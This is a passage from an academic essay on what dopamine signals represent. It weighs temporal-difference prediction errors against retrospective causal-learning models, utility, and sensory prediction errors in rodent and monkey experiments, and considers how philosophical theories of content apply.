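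On some trials, the scene jumped forward. With the estimates above, a jump from the first place to the fourth gives an error of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62, and a jump from the second place to the fourth gives 0.52, although the value on arrival is 0.8 both times. On other trials, the scene froze or moved at a different speed.

| Change to the trip | If dopamine follows value | If dopamine follows δ | What Kim and colleagues found |
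|---|---|---|---|
| A long or a short jump to the same place | Same new level after both | Brief burst, larger after the long jump | Burst peaking at 2.25 times the top of the normal ramp after the long jump, 1.35 times after the short one |
| A five-second pause | Signal stays up | Signal falls to baseline | Signal fell to baseline, then burst when the scene moved again |
| Scene at double or half speed | Same level at the goal | Higher ramp when fast, lower when slow | Higher when fast, lower when slow |

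The long jump provides the strongest evidence. The mouse landed 70 per cent of the way along the corridor, where value must be lower than at the goal, yet dopamine rose to more than twice its usual peak. The pause is weaker evidence because, as Kim and colleagues note, a mouse might take the frozen scene to mean that the trial was over, and value would then fall too. In a further experiment with jumps of equal length from three starting points, the bursts were larger nearer the goal. This suggests that value rises more steeply as the mouse approaches the goal, as it must if the dopamine ramp reflects prediction errors.

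The bursts were larger when more water was at stake, and jumps and changes of speed made no difference to dopamine in mice that hadn't learned to expect water in the corridor. This suggests that the mice weren't merely startled by the jump. The effects didn't require a corridor, since a black bar that moved down a screen towards the point where water came also produced ramps, and bursts when it jumped.

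Individual neurons behaved in much the same way. Of 18 dopamine neurons tested with the long jump, 14 fired significantly more than on normal trips, including some whose firing ramped down on the way to the reward. A sensor for dopamine itself in the striatum gave results similar to the calcium measurements. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, another study of mice in virtual corridors, also found ramps that a model based on prediction errors could reproduce. The ramps grew steeper as the mice learned the task.

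These experiments extend the case that dopamine tracks change in value from brief events to gradual ones. They also bear on whether "expected" refers to the animal's own estimate or to its real prospects. On a familiar trip to a guaranteed reward, the real expected return, counted from the previous moment, doesn't rise once we account for discounting. So if bursts and ramps represent changes in the mouse's real prospects, the ramp is wrong on every ordinary trip. The ramp can be right if it represents changes in the mouse's estimates, provided that these estimates steepen more than they should.

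Kim and colleagues suggest that learning doesn't flatten the ramps because the mouse can keep track of its position from the walls of the corridor. A mouse that waits in the dark for a delayed reward must rely on its sense of time, which becomes less precise as it waits. This uncertainty could make its estimates of value less steep near the reward, which would explain why most experiments with a cue and a delay show no ramp. The jumps don't test this explanation.

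### A correlate of value and a representation of value

The size of the ramp also correlated with how much the mice licked in anticipation of the water. Nobody infers that dopamine represents licking, since the mice's licking doesn't explain what dopamine is for. We should also ask whether δ explains what dopamine is for before inferring from a correlation that dopamine represents δ. Kim and colleagues use "representation" for the information that dopamine neurons convey to other neurons, and they say that their results leave open what the dopamine does when it reaches those neurons. On the function-based theories, the content of the signal depends on what the dopamine does there.

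A cell can recover value by adding up changes in value. When γ is close to 1, estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 give changes of about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and adding these to the starting value of 0.1 gives 0.8. Kim and colleagues point out that cells receiving dopamine might do something like this. If they did, and used the total to decide whether a reward was worth the effort, the total could represent value even though the dopamine neurons' firing represented change, because the total and the firing would be different vehicles.

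The neuroscientist Berke asks how an increase in dopamine could trigger learning at some times and movement at others. He proposes that the cells receiving dopamine switch abruptly between a mode for learning and a mode for performance, and that local controls on the dopamine fibres shape the release that drives motivation, independently of the neurons' firing. Kim and colleagues found that firing was enough to explain the seconds-long ramps they measured. They accept that firing and release may diverge over minutes.

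More recent evidence comes from *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, in which Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue that the brief bursts contribute to an animal's response to a cue as well as to what it learns about the cue. On Millikan's rule, a burst would then have two consumers. Strengthening connections helps when an outcome has exceeded the estimate, while moving towards a reward helps when there is a reward worth moving for, which is closer to the condition in the value reading. The same burst could therefore have a different content for each consumer, even though its correlation with δ is the same for both.

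### Looking back from reward to cue

All of this assumes that the brain learns by correcting estimates of value. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose instead that when something important happens, such as the arrival of a drop of sugar water, the animal looks back through its memory for what came before. This could save effort, because an animal encounters many stimuli but few rewards.

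Looking back gives different numbers from looking ahead. Suppose an animal hears 100 tones and gets 10 drops, and each drop follows a tone. Looking ahead, a tone brings a drop 10 per cent of the time. Looking back, a tone came before 100 per cent of the drops. The model stores the backward figure and works out the forward one by Bayes' rule:

P(drop after tone) = P(tone before drop) × P(drop) / P(tone)

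With these numbers, that is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

The model also subtracts how often the tone would have been present by chance, combines the backward and forward figures, and accounts for other events that could explain the sugar. The result is the *adjusted net contingency for causal relations*, or ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"). In this model, dopamine marks an event as a *meaningful causal target*, an event whose causes the animal should learn. Sugar is one from the start, and a tone becomes one when the animal concludes that it causes sugar.

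The model reproduces many of the classic findings, including blocking and larger responses to larger rewards, so those findings can't show which algorithm is right. Jeong and colleagues therefore measured dopamine in mice in eleven tests for which the two accounts predict different results.

In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Prediction errors should be largest for the first drops and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. On the backward model, the dopamine response should grow, because it reflects a running record of past drops that starts out empty. The response grew in every mouse. It was also larger after longer waits between drops, whereas prediction errors should be larger when a drop comes sooner than expected.

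Another test used a short tone that was always followed by a drop of sugar three seconds later. Because the tones came at random times, a second tone sometimes sounded before the first drop arrived. In a standard temporal difference model, the second tone restarts the three-second wait as if the first drop had been lost, so δ is negative. The mice's dopamine rose instead, though less than for a single tone.

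Jeong and colleagues also taught mice a sequence of two cues followed by sugar, and blocked dopamine activity from the second cue until the sugar came. In their prediction-error model, this should have stopped the mice from learning about the first cue, because that learning has to come through the second. Every mouse still learned, and the first cue came to raise dopamine.

If the backward model is right, none of the four readings gives the content of a burst. The closest candidate is "this is an event whose causes are worth learning", together with an instruction to learn what came before it. Whether the burst is correct would then depend on the event's importance and what it is associated with, rather than on how an outcome compares with an estimate of value. Shea would need a new argument that the signal is about the learner's own estimate, because the existing one relies on the signal's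 role in correcting that estimate.

Temporal difference models may still be correct, however, because their predictions depend on how states are defined, especially for periods when nothing is happening. Jeong and colleagues tested the usual assumptions about states but could not rule out others, and they concede that there is "unlimited flexibility in assuming the state space used by animals".

### Free water and announced water

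Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, looked for a case where the choice of states makes a visible difference. They trained 30 mice to expect water after smell A, which was followed by water 75 per cent of the time. Smell A came on 40 per cent of trials, and smell B, which was never followed by water, came on 20 per cent. Nothing happened on the other 40 per cent.

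For one group, water then began to arrive without warning on those empty trials, again 75 per cent of the time. A second group got the same extra water, but a new smell, C, always came before it. Water still followed smell A as often as before, but A now raised the chance of water by less. A common measure of contingency, ΔP, is the chance of water with A minus the chance without it. In both groups, ΔP fell from 0.75 (0.75 − 0) to 0.25 (0.75 − 0.5). The backward figure was also the same in both groups, since A now came before half of all the water.

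Yet the groups behaved differently. Mice that got the extra water without warning licked less after smell A, and their dopamine response to that smell dropped sharply. Mice that got smell C before the extra water kept licking as much after smell A, and their dopamine response to it fell only slightly.

Temporal difference learning can explain this because δ at smell A compares the new estimate with the estimate just before the smell. If free water can arrive at any moment, the wait already has some value, so smell A raises the estimate by less. If smell C always comes before the free water, the next water is at least a few seconds away and the wait has less value. The explanation works only if the model assigns value to the wait between trials, and Qian and colleagues show that different ways of doing this give different predictions.

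| Model | Response to smell A with free water | Response to smell A with announced water |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal difference, no states during the wait | No change | No change |
| Temporal difference, perfect timing of the wait | Falls | Falls about as much |
| Temporal difference, one state for the whole wait | Falls | Falls less, but matching the size of the drop takes unusually steep discounting |
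| Temporal difference, beliefs about the stage of the wait | Falls | Falls less |
| ANCCR | Falls | Falls about as much |
| Recorded dopamine | Fell | Fell less |

The model that fitted best assumes that a mouse doesn't know exactly how far through the wait it is. The mouse has a *belief state*, a set of probabilities for the situations it could be in. The model has two such situations, an early stage when the next trial is some way off and a late stage when a trial could start at any moment. The value of the wait is the average of the two stages' values, weighted by these probabilities.

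For example, suppose the early stage is worth 0.2, the late stage 0.5 and the arrival of smell A 0.75, with no discounting. If the mouse assigns a probability of 0.1 to being in the late stage, it values the wait at 0.23, so smell A produces an error of 0.52. When that probability has risen to 0.9 later in the wait, the mouse values the wait at 0.47, and the same smell produces an error of 0.28.

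The mice's licking fitted this model. After smell B, which meant no water for at least one trial, mice in the free-water group stopped licking and then gradually started again as the next trial drew near. This model, unlike one with a single state for the whole wait, can explain why they started again. It also predicts a smaller dopamine response to smell A when a mouse has been licking a lot just before it. The eight free-water mice whose dopamine was recorded showed this tendency, though the average effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

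Qian and colleagues designed the two stages by hand to suit the task, so they might simply have found a set of states that works. To check, they trained small artificial neural networks that learned from δ and received only the smells and the water as input. The networks reproduced the pattern, and researchers could read the probabilities of the two stages fairly well from the networks' activity. ANCCR did not reproduce it under any of about 21,000 combinations of settings. It computes the backward figure first, and that figure hardly differs between the groups.

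*What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, interprets the results as reaffirming the link between dopamine and temporal difference errors. If that is right, the estimate in "this outcome exceeded the estimate" is an average over the situations the mouse might be in, which makes it harder to treat the burst as a report about the world alone. Two mice could smell the same odor at the same moment, with the same chance of water, and have different but equally correct bursts because one was surer than the other that a trial was about to start.

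### Replies and results from 2026

The head of the group that ran the corridor experiments answered Jeong and colleagues in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* He argues that temporal difference learning is a broad family of models, and that a fair test should target features they all share, such as a response to change in value. Dopamine rises with jumps towards the reward and falls with jumps away from it, but ANCCR didn't reproduce this pattern when his group simulated the jumps, although Jeong and colleagues say that ANCCR accounts for the ramps. He adds that ANCCR needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a more likely reward fails to come.

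Defenders of the backward model also have a result from a virtual corridor. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that mice running down a corridor for sugar water showed dopamine ramps when the pause between trials was short but not when it was long. The mice ran about equally fast just before the reward in both cases. Kim and colleagues' explanation concerns what a mouse can see on the way to the reward, which didn't change. A defender of prediction errors would have to explain why a longer pause between trials changes how value rises within a trial.

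Two papers from 2026 strengthen the case for the backward model. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave mice a tone followed by sugar water, with pauses of either 60 or 600 seconds between trials. Mice took an average of 94 trials to start licking at the tone with the short pause and 8.8 with the long one. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively. Learning therefore took about the same total time in both groups, and nine-tenths of the short-pause group's trials seem to have added nothing to their learning. A temporal difference model can accommodate this result if its learning rate α is made proportional to the time between rewards, but nothing in the model requires that. In the backward model, this proportionality follows from how learning works.

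The other paper is about forgetting. Animals that stop responding to a cue because it no longer brings a reward usually relearn it very quickly, so some memory must survive. On the backward model, the memory survives because a tone without sugar doesn't prompt the animal to look back. Only sugar that arrives without the tone can weaken the memory that the tone comes before sugar.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested this with two tones, A and B, each followed by sugar half the time. One group of mice then heard only tone A, without sugar, until they stopped responding to it. For a second group, tone A also came without sugar, but sugar still followed tone B on some trials. Sugar was then withheld after tone B as well, before both tones were again followed by sugar half the time. The first group relearned A within a few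 trials. The second took as long as it had the first time, and 40 per cent of its mice never relearned A. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at the moment sugar arrived after tone B, the memory of A survived and the mice relearned it quickly.

A prediction-error model can explain the difference between the first two groups if it assumes that animals store separate memories for separate hidden situations. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran a third group, which heard only tone A without sugar for five days and then only tone B with sugar. On this account, the memory of A should already have been stored separately when sugar returned, and because A was no longer played, no further error about it could arise. Even so, these mice relearned A more slowly than B. The paper also reports that a network of the kind that had matched Qian and colleagues' results failed to reproduce the difference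 between the first two groups.

Each algorithm now explains some results that the other explains badly. ANCCR fails to explain the results with announced water and, according to its critics, those with the jumps. Temporal difference models with beliefs do not readily explain why a memory fades because rewards came without the cue. A third algorithm might explain both sets of results, or dopamine might contribute to more than one kind of learning.

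### One burst under two algorithms

Some dopamine bursts would be correct under one of these algorithms and mistaken under the other. In their 2022 experiments, Jeong and colleagues stopped giving mice sugar after a tone. The mice soon stopped licking at the tone, but the tone still raised dopamine long afterwards. If a burst means that things have turned out better than estimated, these bursts were wrong, since the mice no longer expected sugar and none was coming. If a burst means that the tone is an event whose causes are worth learning, these bursts could have been right, because the tone had come before every earlier delivery of sugar.

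A reading on which the signal is often wrong can still be the right one, because frequent false alarms don't rule out a content, as the vervet's eagle call shows. A leftover response to a useless tone could therefore be a real mistake. To choose between the readings, we need to know what the burst causes. On Millikan's rule, if the burst raises an estimate of value, its content is the condition under which raising the estimate has been useful, and if it sets off a search for earlier events, its content is the condition under which searching has been useful. Shea's theory also requires us to know the algorithm, because the explanation of how the system performs its task depends on which algorithm it uses. A recording that fits δ closely is evidence about content only to the extent that it is evidence for the algorithm that uses δ.

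The two contents may be closer than the dispute suggests. Qian and colleagues point out that δ at a cue subtracts what the animal would have expected without the cue, and that one standard way to define a causal effect is to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. For an action in a fully observable setting with no hidden common causes, the average δ is the action's causal effect on the expected return. A burst after a lever press could then equally represent how much good the press did or how much better things were than estimated.

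The change-in-value and causal readings differ on whether a dopamine burst is correct when a hidden factor causes both the cue and the reward, as is normal in these experiments. The computer that plays the tone also releases the sugar, so playing the same tone from another loudspeaker would bring the mouse no sugar. A burst at the tone would be correct if it meant that the mouse's estimate of value had risen, but wrong if it meant that the tone had made sugar more likely.

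## Experiments on features of outcomes other than value

In most of the experiments so far, the only feature of an outcome that mattered was how much juice, water or sugar the animal got. But juice also has a flavour, and an animal can be wrong about the flavour while being right about the amount. If dopamine neurons respond to several kinds of error, a burst might mean "more reward than estimated *or* a different flavour from the one predicted", which is the disjunction problem again. It is also unclear whether the response to reward concerns the amount of juice or what the juice is worth to the animal.

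### Amount of juice and worth to the animal

Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, had monkeys choose between liquid and food rewards that varied in amount and risk. The choices were consistent enough to place every reward on a single scale of subjective value. The responses of single dopamine neurons followed that scale, so the amount, risk and type of a reward changed a neuron's response to the extent that they changed the monkey's choices.

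In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (Stauffer, Lak and Schultz, 2014), the same researchers then separated the worth of juice from its volume. They used each monkey's choices between gambles and safe amounts to measure its *utility function*, a curve that shows how much each amount of juice is worth to the monkey. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between a safe 0.76 ml and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml. If 0.1 ml has a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5. So the first 0.66 ml above the minimum was worth as much to the monkey as the last 0.44 ml. The researchers filled in the rest of the curve using further gambles with 0.76 ml as one of the outcomes. The curve was steepest in the middle and flatter at both ends.

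Next, the researchers recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys saw cues for three gambles and had no choice to make. In each gamble, the better outcome exceeded the average by 0.15 ml.

| Possible amounts | Average | Surplus of the better outcome | Slope of the utility curve | Response to the better outcome (effect size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
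| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.15 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | 0.15 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

The middle of the three responses was about twice as large as the other two, as expected if bursts represent the marginal utility of the surplus, meaning the extra worth it adds. If bursts represented millilitres above the estimate, the three responses should have been equal. The evidence is weaker for pauses, which did not significantly follow utility across the neurons as a group. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because the neurons already fire slowly and have little room to slow down.

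On the change reading, a burst concerns a return that is a sum of utilities rather than volumes. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so the utility curve doesn't determine how many units a burst represents. It does determine the ratio between one surplus and another, which is what we need to compare bursts.

The signal might match the monkeys' choices because their preferences shaped it, or because it shaped their preferences. Stauffer and colleagues trained a temporal difference model on the responses they had recorded to four amounts of juice. The trained model assigned a higher value to a gamble on 0.1 or 1.2 ml than to a gamble on 0.5 or 0.8 ml, although both average 0.65 ml. The monkeys also preferred the first gamble. The researchers add that this does not show that dopamine is the original source of utility. If it were, the monkeys' choices would not be an independent measure of worth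 to compare with the signal, just as pressing a lever to get an electrode's effect is not independent evidence that the effect is good.

Later recordings suggest that the dopamine signal tracks subjective value from trial to trial. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, monkeys bid for juice. Their bids showed how much they valued it on each trial, and the dopamine response varied with that value. Many responses began with a burst that probably reflected only the detection of a cue, followed by a part that reflected value. Averaging over a few hundred milliseconds may therefore make two signals in quick succession look like one burst.

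### A change of flavour

Testing whether dopamine neurons respond to anything besides value requires changing an outcome without making it better or worse. Takahashi and colleagues (2017) did this by switching the flavour of a reward, and the neurons fired more after the switch. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, analysed a variant of the task in which rats smelled one of two odours and then went to a well on the left or right. The well delivered one or three drops of a grape or tropical punch drink.

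The rats had no significant preference between the drinks when they could drink freely from two bottles. They responded equally fast for either flavour, but faster for three drops than for one. In each session, the researchers first left out expected drops, then added unexpected ones. They then changed the flavour without changing the number of drops, once for all three drops and once for only one of them.

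The 30 probable dopamine neurons paused when drops were missing and fired more when extra drops came, as usual. They also fired more when the flavour changed, by about the same amount whether grape replaced punch or punch replaced grape, so a single neuron's firing showed that something had changed but not what.

The pattern across the neurons contained more information. Stalnaker and colleagues used some of the trials to work out the typical pattern for each flavour change, then matched the remaining trials to these patterns. As early as 175 milliseconds after a drop, they could tell which flavour had arrived, but only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only in the early trials after the change. Once the rats were used to the new flavour, the matches were no better than chance. The pattern therefore varies with grape that the rat did not predict, or with the absence of the punch it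 did predict. It does not represent grape as such, since the rats were still tasting grape at the end of the block.

Brain scans of people gave a similar result. Pictures predicted sweet or savoury food smells that the participants found equally pleasant. When the experimenters swapped the smells, midbrain activity differed between an unexpected sweet smell and an unexpected savoury one on the first trial after the swap but not on later ones.

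These results show that an experimenter with a computer can decode the information, but function-based theories require more. The 30 neurons came from seven rats, so no single brain contained the whole pattern used for decoding. Each dopamine neuron also branches widely, and the dopamine it releases spreads and mixes with that of its neighbours, so a cell in the striatum may receive only the mixture. On Millikan's theory, the pattern has a content only if some circuit responds to it differently from other patterns with the same total activity, and has benefited from doing so.

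### An error for every feature

A learner that predicts flavours can use almost the same formula as one that predicts reward. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review the mathematics, which starts from the *successor representation*. This is a set of estimates of how often the learner will visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted. A more general version makes predictions about features such as "grape" instead of whole states. Let fⱼ(s′) be 1 if feature j is present in the new state and 0 if it is not, and let Mⱼ(s) be the estimate, made in state s, of how much of that feature is still to come. The prediction error for the feature is:

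δⱼ = fⱼ(s′) + γMⱼ(s′) − Mⱼ(s)

This is the reward formula with the feature in place of r and Mⱼ in place of V. Each feature has its own error, so the learner computes a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single number.

The reward prediction error can be recovered from the list. Suppose each feature has a fixed worth wⱼ, so that the reward is the sum of wⱼfⱼ(s′) and the value of a state is the sum of wⱼMⱼ(s). Multiplying each δⱼ by its worth and adding up the results gives:

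Σ wⱼδⱼ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ

The reverse is impossible, because many different lists have the same weighted sum.

Carvalho and colleagues describe a theory in which dopamine neurons carry such a list. Nobody knows which neurons carry which errors, so simulations of the theory add up the errors for all features to compare it with recordings of firing. They also shrink negative errors to a quarter of their size, since firing can rise much further above its usual rate than it can fall below it. The table applies this method to single drops, each worth 1, at the end of a trial.

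| Event | Grape error | Punch error | Reward error | Sum, with negative errors at a quarter | Recorded firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape without warning | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | Rises |
| Predicted grape is missing | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | Falls |
| Punch in place of grape | −1 | +1 | 0 | +0.75 | Rises |

The theory explains why the neurons fire more after a change of flavour even though the reward error is zero. A plain sum of the errors for the missing grape flavour and the unexpected punch flavour would be zero, but the neurons' firing rises more for the punch than it falls for the missing grape.

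### Whether value explains the flavour response

The same numbers also fit an account on which every error concerns value. Suppose the rat separately estimates the value it will get from grape and the value it will get from punch. When punch replaces grape, the rat gets one unit less grape value than it estimated and one unit more punch value. The errors are −1 and +1, as in the table, but on this account no neuron represents a flavour error that is independent of value.

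In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) develop a model of this kind, with separate errors for different types of reward. Keeping the estimates separate would help an animal whose needs change. A rat that has just drunk its fill could give less weight to liquids and still use what it has learned about where food is.

Millidge and colleagues also reanalysed Lak and colleagues' recordings. Some neurons tracked overall subjective value, whatever the reward, but others responded differently to juice and banana. The researchers compared responses to the cues for the largest amounts of each, which the monkey preferred to the other outcomes. Under the standard model, both cues should have produced similar positive responses in every neuron, but the responses varied. Day-to-day changes in the monkey's tastes don't explain this, because one neuron that followed value alone and one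 that favoured juice were recorded on the same day. A single scale of value can therefore fit the neurons as a group even if some of them depart from it.

Another model divides a single value estimate among many neurons. Each group of neurons, or channel, gets one feature φᵢ of the situation, with a weight wᵢ that reflects how strongly that feature predicts reward. With N channels, the error in channel i is:

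δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ[γφᵢ(s′) − φᵢ(s)]

The N errors add up to the ordinary δ. When a reward arrives, every channel gets an equal share of it, so all the neurons respond. Before that, r is zero and each channel responds only to changes in its own feature.

In a virtual maze, mice saw towers on both sides of a corridor and got a reward for turning towards the side with more of them. Recordings showed that different dopamine neurons responded to the mouse's position, the direction of its view or towers on one side, but that the neurons responded much more uniformly to the reward.

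To test whether neurons that fire for towers on one side simply detect those towers, researchers compared towers that appeared on the side that was already ahead with towers on the side that was behind. Another tower on the left makes the mouse's likely choice safer if there have been five on the left and two on the right, but more doubtful if the numbers are reversed. The neurons that preferred one side fired much more strongly for towers there when that side was already ahead. Their firing depended on how a tower changed the chance of reward, so "the towers on the left have just raised the expected return by this much" is a better candidate for the content of a left-preferring neuron's signal than "a tower on the left".

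These models make the flavour experiments weaker evidence for errors about anything other than value. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) accept in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that parallel value estimates can explain both the response to a change of flavour and the variety among neurons in complex tasks. To distinguish a value error from a sensory error, an experimenter needs a feature that has no value to the animal. The feature's weight w is zero, so it contributes nothing to any value error, however badly the animal predicted it.

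### Errors about neutral sounds

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played rats sounds that had never come with food. Sound A was followed by sound B, and sound C was followed by sound D. Nothing else happened, and the rats had no task. While the sounds played, the researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum.

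All four sounds raised dopamine at first, and the response to each shrank as the sound became familiar. It shrank faster and further for B and D, which another sound predicted, than for A and C, which came without warning. Costa and colleagues then recorded from the nucleus accumbens in further groups of rats, with two changes to the experiment.

In five rats, the experimenters reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C. The response to B and D returned at once, though the rats had heard these sounds just as often as the others. In six rats, the experimenters exchanged the second sounds, so that A led to D and C led to B. Dopamine again rose at B and D, but more slowly than before, over about three seconds. Only the pairings were new in this test, since every sound was familiar and still came in its usual first or second place.

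The sounds could have had some value to the rats. A new sound might carry useful information, and the novelty bonus that Kakade and Dayan describe would give it a small reward. Costa and colleagues reply that rats do not work to obtain sounds trained in this way. They add that if the sounds were rewarding, the response to A and C should have grown during training, as the response to a cue for food does, but it shrank.

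The argument from shrinking isn't decisive, because a novelty bonus shrinks as well. Suppose B is worth 0.3 while it is new. As the rat learns that A precedes B, the error moves from B to A, just as it moves from juice to a light. The response to B then falls both because the bonus fades and because B is increasingly predicted. The response to A falls only because the bonus fades, and the error transferred from B partly offsets that fall. This gives the pattern that the researchers found. The result of reversing the order also fits, since B is then no longer predicted.

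The exchanged pairs are harder to explain this way. If B and D are equally familiar, they have equal bonuses, say 0.1 each. After A, the rat's estimate is 0.1 because it expects B. When D comes instead, the rat still gets 0.1, so the value error is zero and dopamine should not have changed, but it rose.

A defender of the value interpretation could say that the pairing of A with D is new, and that the brain assigns extra value to this novelty. But to register that the pairing is new, the brain must already have detected that D was not the sound A predicted. It must therefore compute a sensory prediction error somewhere, and the remaining dispute is whether dopamine carries that error or the value the brain places on it. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because this test used only six rats.

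Akam and Walton (2021), in *What is dopamine doing in model-based reinforcement learning?*, consider the possibility that dopamine neurons carry reward errors and separately respond to surprise, and that the two together explain why dopamine affects what animals learn about neutral events. The surprise signal could work simply by making other circuits learn more from whatever had just happened, without specifying what the animal got wrong.

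The effects of the signal matter as much as its causes. In earlier experiments, researchers briefly activated rats' dopamine neurons as a neutral sound began, and the rats learned an association with that sound that they would otherwise have missed. Suppressing the neurons impaired such learning. Costa and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect in their own rats. After the neutral phase, they paired B with food. Rats with normal brain function then searched for food more during A than during C, although neither sound had ever been paired with food, so they must have remembered that A led to B. Rats whose dopamine response to the predicted sounds had shrunk more did better on this test.

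That correlation comes from six rats. In the same test, dopamine rose about equally for A and C, even though the rats' behaviour distinguished them. The experiments that manipulate dopamine are stronger evidence that it contributes to learning about neutral events, but it could contribute without carrying an error about any particular event. It might only permit learning, while the circuits that receive it determine what is learned.

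Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the original theory. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the original reward-error interpretation "probably too simple". Dudhabhate and Costa go further and think that learning without any reward is incompatible with an error about value alone. Costa also led the experiments with neutral sounds, so their view is not an independent assessment of those experiments. The results with exchanged pairs do favour some response to sensory errors, in a region where the researchers also found ordinary reward errors.

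### A disjunction, a general error or several contents

Suppose dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises both for extra food and for an unexpected but worthless sound. One could take the rise to mean "more reward than estimated or a sound other than the one predicted". This interpretation makes the signal correct on both occasions, but only by adding to its meaning whatever the neurons turn out to respond to.

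The disjunction also explains the signal's effects badly. Suppose a circuit in the striatum uses dopamine to correct its estimate of an action's value. A change of flavour produces a combined signal of +0.75, as in the table, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the circuit raises its estimate by 0.075. The action is worth no more than before, so an accurate estimate has become too high. If the burst meant "more return than estimated", the correction went wrong because the signal was false. That explanation is unavailable if the burst meant "more return *or* a new flavour", since the signal was then true. Shea objected to Neander's account of the toad on the same grounds.

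A more unified proposal is that a burst means "something differed from what was predicted". Like the change reading of the reward signal, it covers new cases without adding a separate meaning for each. But as it stands, it is too general. A missing drop of grape differs from the rat's prediction as much as an unexpected drop of punch does, yet the neurons pause when the grape is missing and burst when the punch arrives. Under this proposal, a burst would be correct in both cases, and the pause would have no meaning.

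The proposal works better if each circuit that receives the signal supplies the subject. In a circuit that estimates value, a burst would mean that value exceeded the estimate, and in a circuit that predicts sounds, it would mean that a sound differed from the one predicted. The general content then resembles the sentence "It is raining here", which has a single meaning but can be true in one town and false in another. When D follows A, the burst would be true for the circuit that predicts sounds and false for the one that estimates value. This suits Millikan's theory. It also means the signal no longer has a single correctness condition, so the general error becomes several contents, one for each receiver.

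Contents could also differ from one sender to another. The clearest case comes from Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), who trained mice to choose left or right according to a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at its rear end, followed an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action a mouse took and how strongly it was predicted to take that action:

action error = action taken − action predicted

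In this formula, an action has the value 1 if the mouse took it and 0 if it did not. If the mouse already turns left on 90 per cent of trials with a certain sound, another left turn gives an error of only 0.1. Reward does not appear in the formula. Greenstreet and colleagues found that the signal strengthens the link between a sound and the action the mouse keeps repeating after it. The mouse cannot learn from this signal alone which action is rewarded, but together with a reward error elsewhere in the brain, the signal can turn a successful choice into a stable habit. This signal differs from the reward signal in its location in the brain, its formula and its effect on learning, so there is no benefit in giving both signals one disjunctive content.

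Shea prefers to assign different contents to different vehicles, which supports this division. But we can apply this principle only once we know what the vehicles are, and for dopamine there are several candidates: a single neuron, a pattern across many neurons, the dopamine concentration at one place, or the early and late parts of one burst.

The choice matters because a list of errors has a separate content for each error, rather than a single disjunctive content. If the grape and punch errors have separate vehicles, a drop of punch in place of grape produces two signals. One means that there was less grape than predicted, the other means that there was more punch, and each can be right or wrong independently. The total of +0.75 appears only when the two are added, and three-quarters of an unexpected drop of grape could produce the same total. The ambiguity arises in the sum, so it matters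 for content only if the receiving circuit gets only the sum.

The case for a separate content is fairly strong for the tail of the striatum. It is weaker for the neurons that respond differently to juice and banana, since nobody has shown that any circuit treats their signals differently. It is weakest for the flavour patterns, which were assembled from several animals. The nucleus accumbens is the hardest to judge. Reward errors and errors about neutral sounds both appear there, but the dopamine measurements average over a small region, so the two kinds of error could come from different neurons, or from the same neurons at slightly different times.

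An experimenter could test whether the pattern is a vehicle by changing it while keeping the total amount of dopamine the same. A rat would taste a new flavour while the experimenter activated one set of dopamine neurons in some sessions and another set, equally strongly, in others. If the rat learned about different features of the drink in the two cases, the receiving circuits would be responding to which neurons fired, and the two patterns could have different contents. If it learned the same thing in both cases, it would not matter to the receiving circuits which neurons fired, and on a consumer-based theory the two patterns would share whatever content the total has.

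## How far along the causal chain the content lies

On the change reading, a burst after a lever press means that the press brought more return than the animal estimated. But the return could be any of several events: a light comes on, sweet juice touches the tongue, the juice reaches the gut, sugar and water pass into the blood, the body regains what it was short of, or the animal survives to breed. In the wild, each of these events usually leads to the next, so a burst that correlates with one correlates with them all. Experimenters can separate them by preventing a chosen event from leading to the next.

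The dopamine burst follows the light or the taste within a fraction of a second, but the water in juice takes about ten minutes to reach the blood. Most of what makes juice valuable to the animal therefore happens after the burst has ended.

### Sweetness without energy

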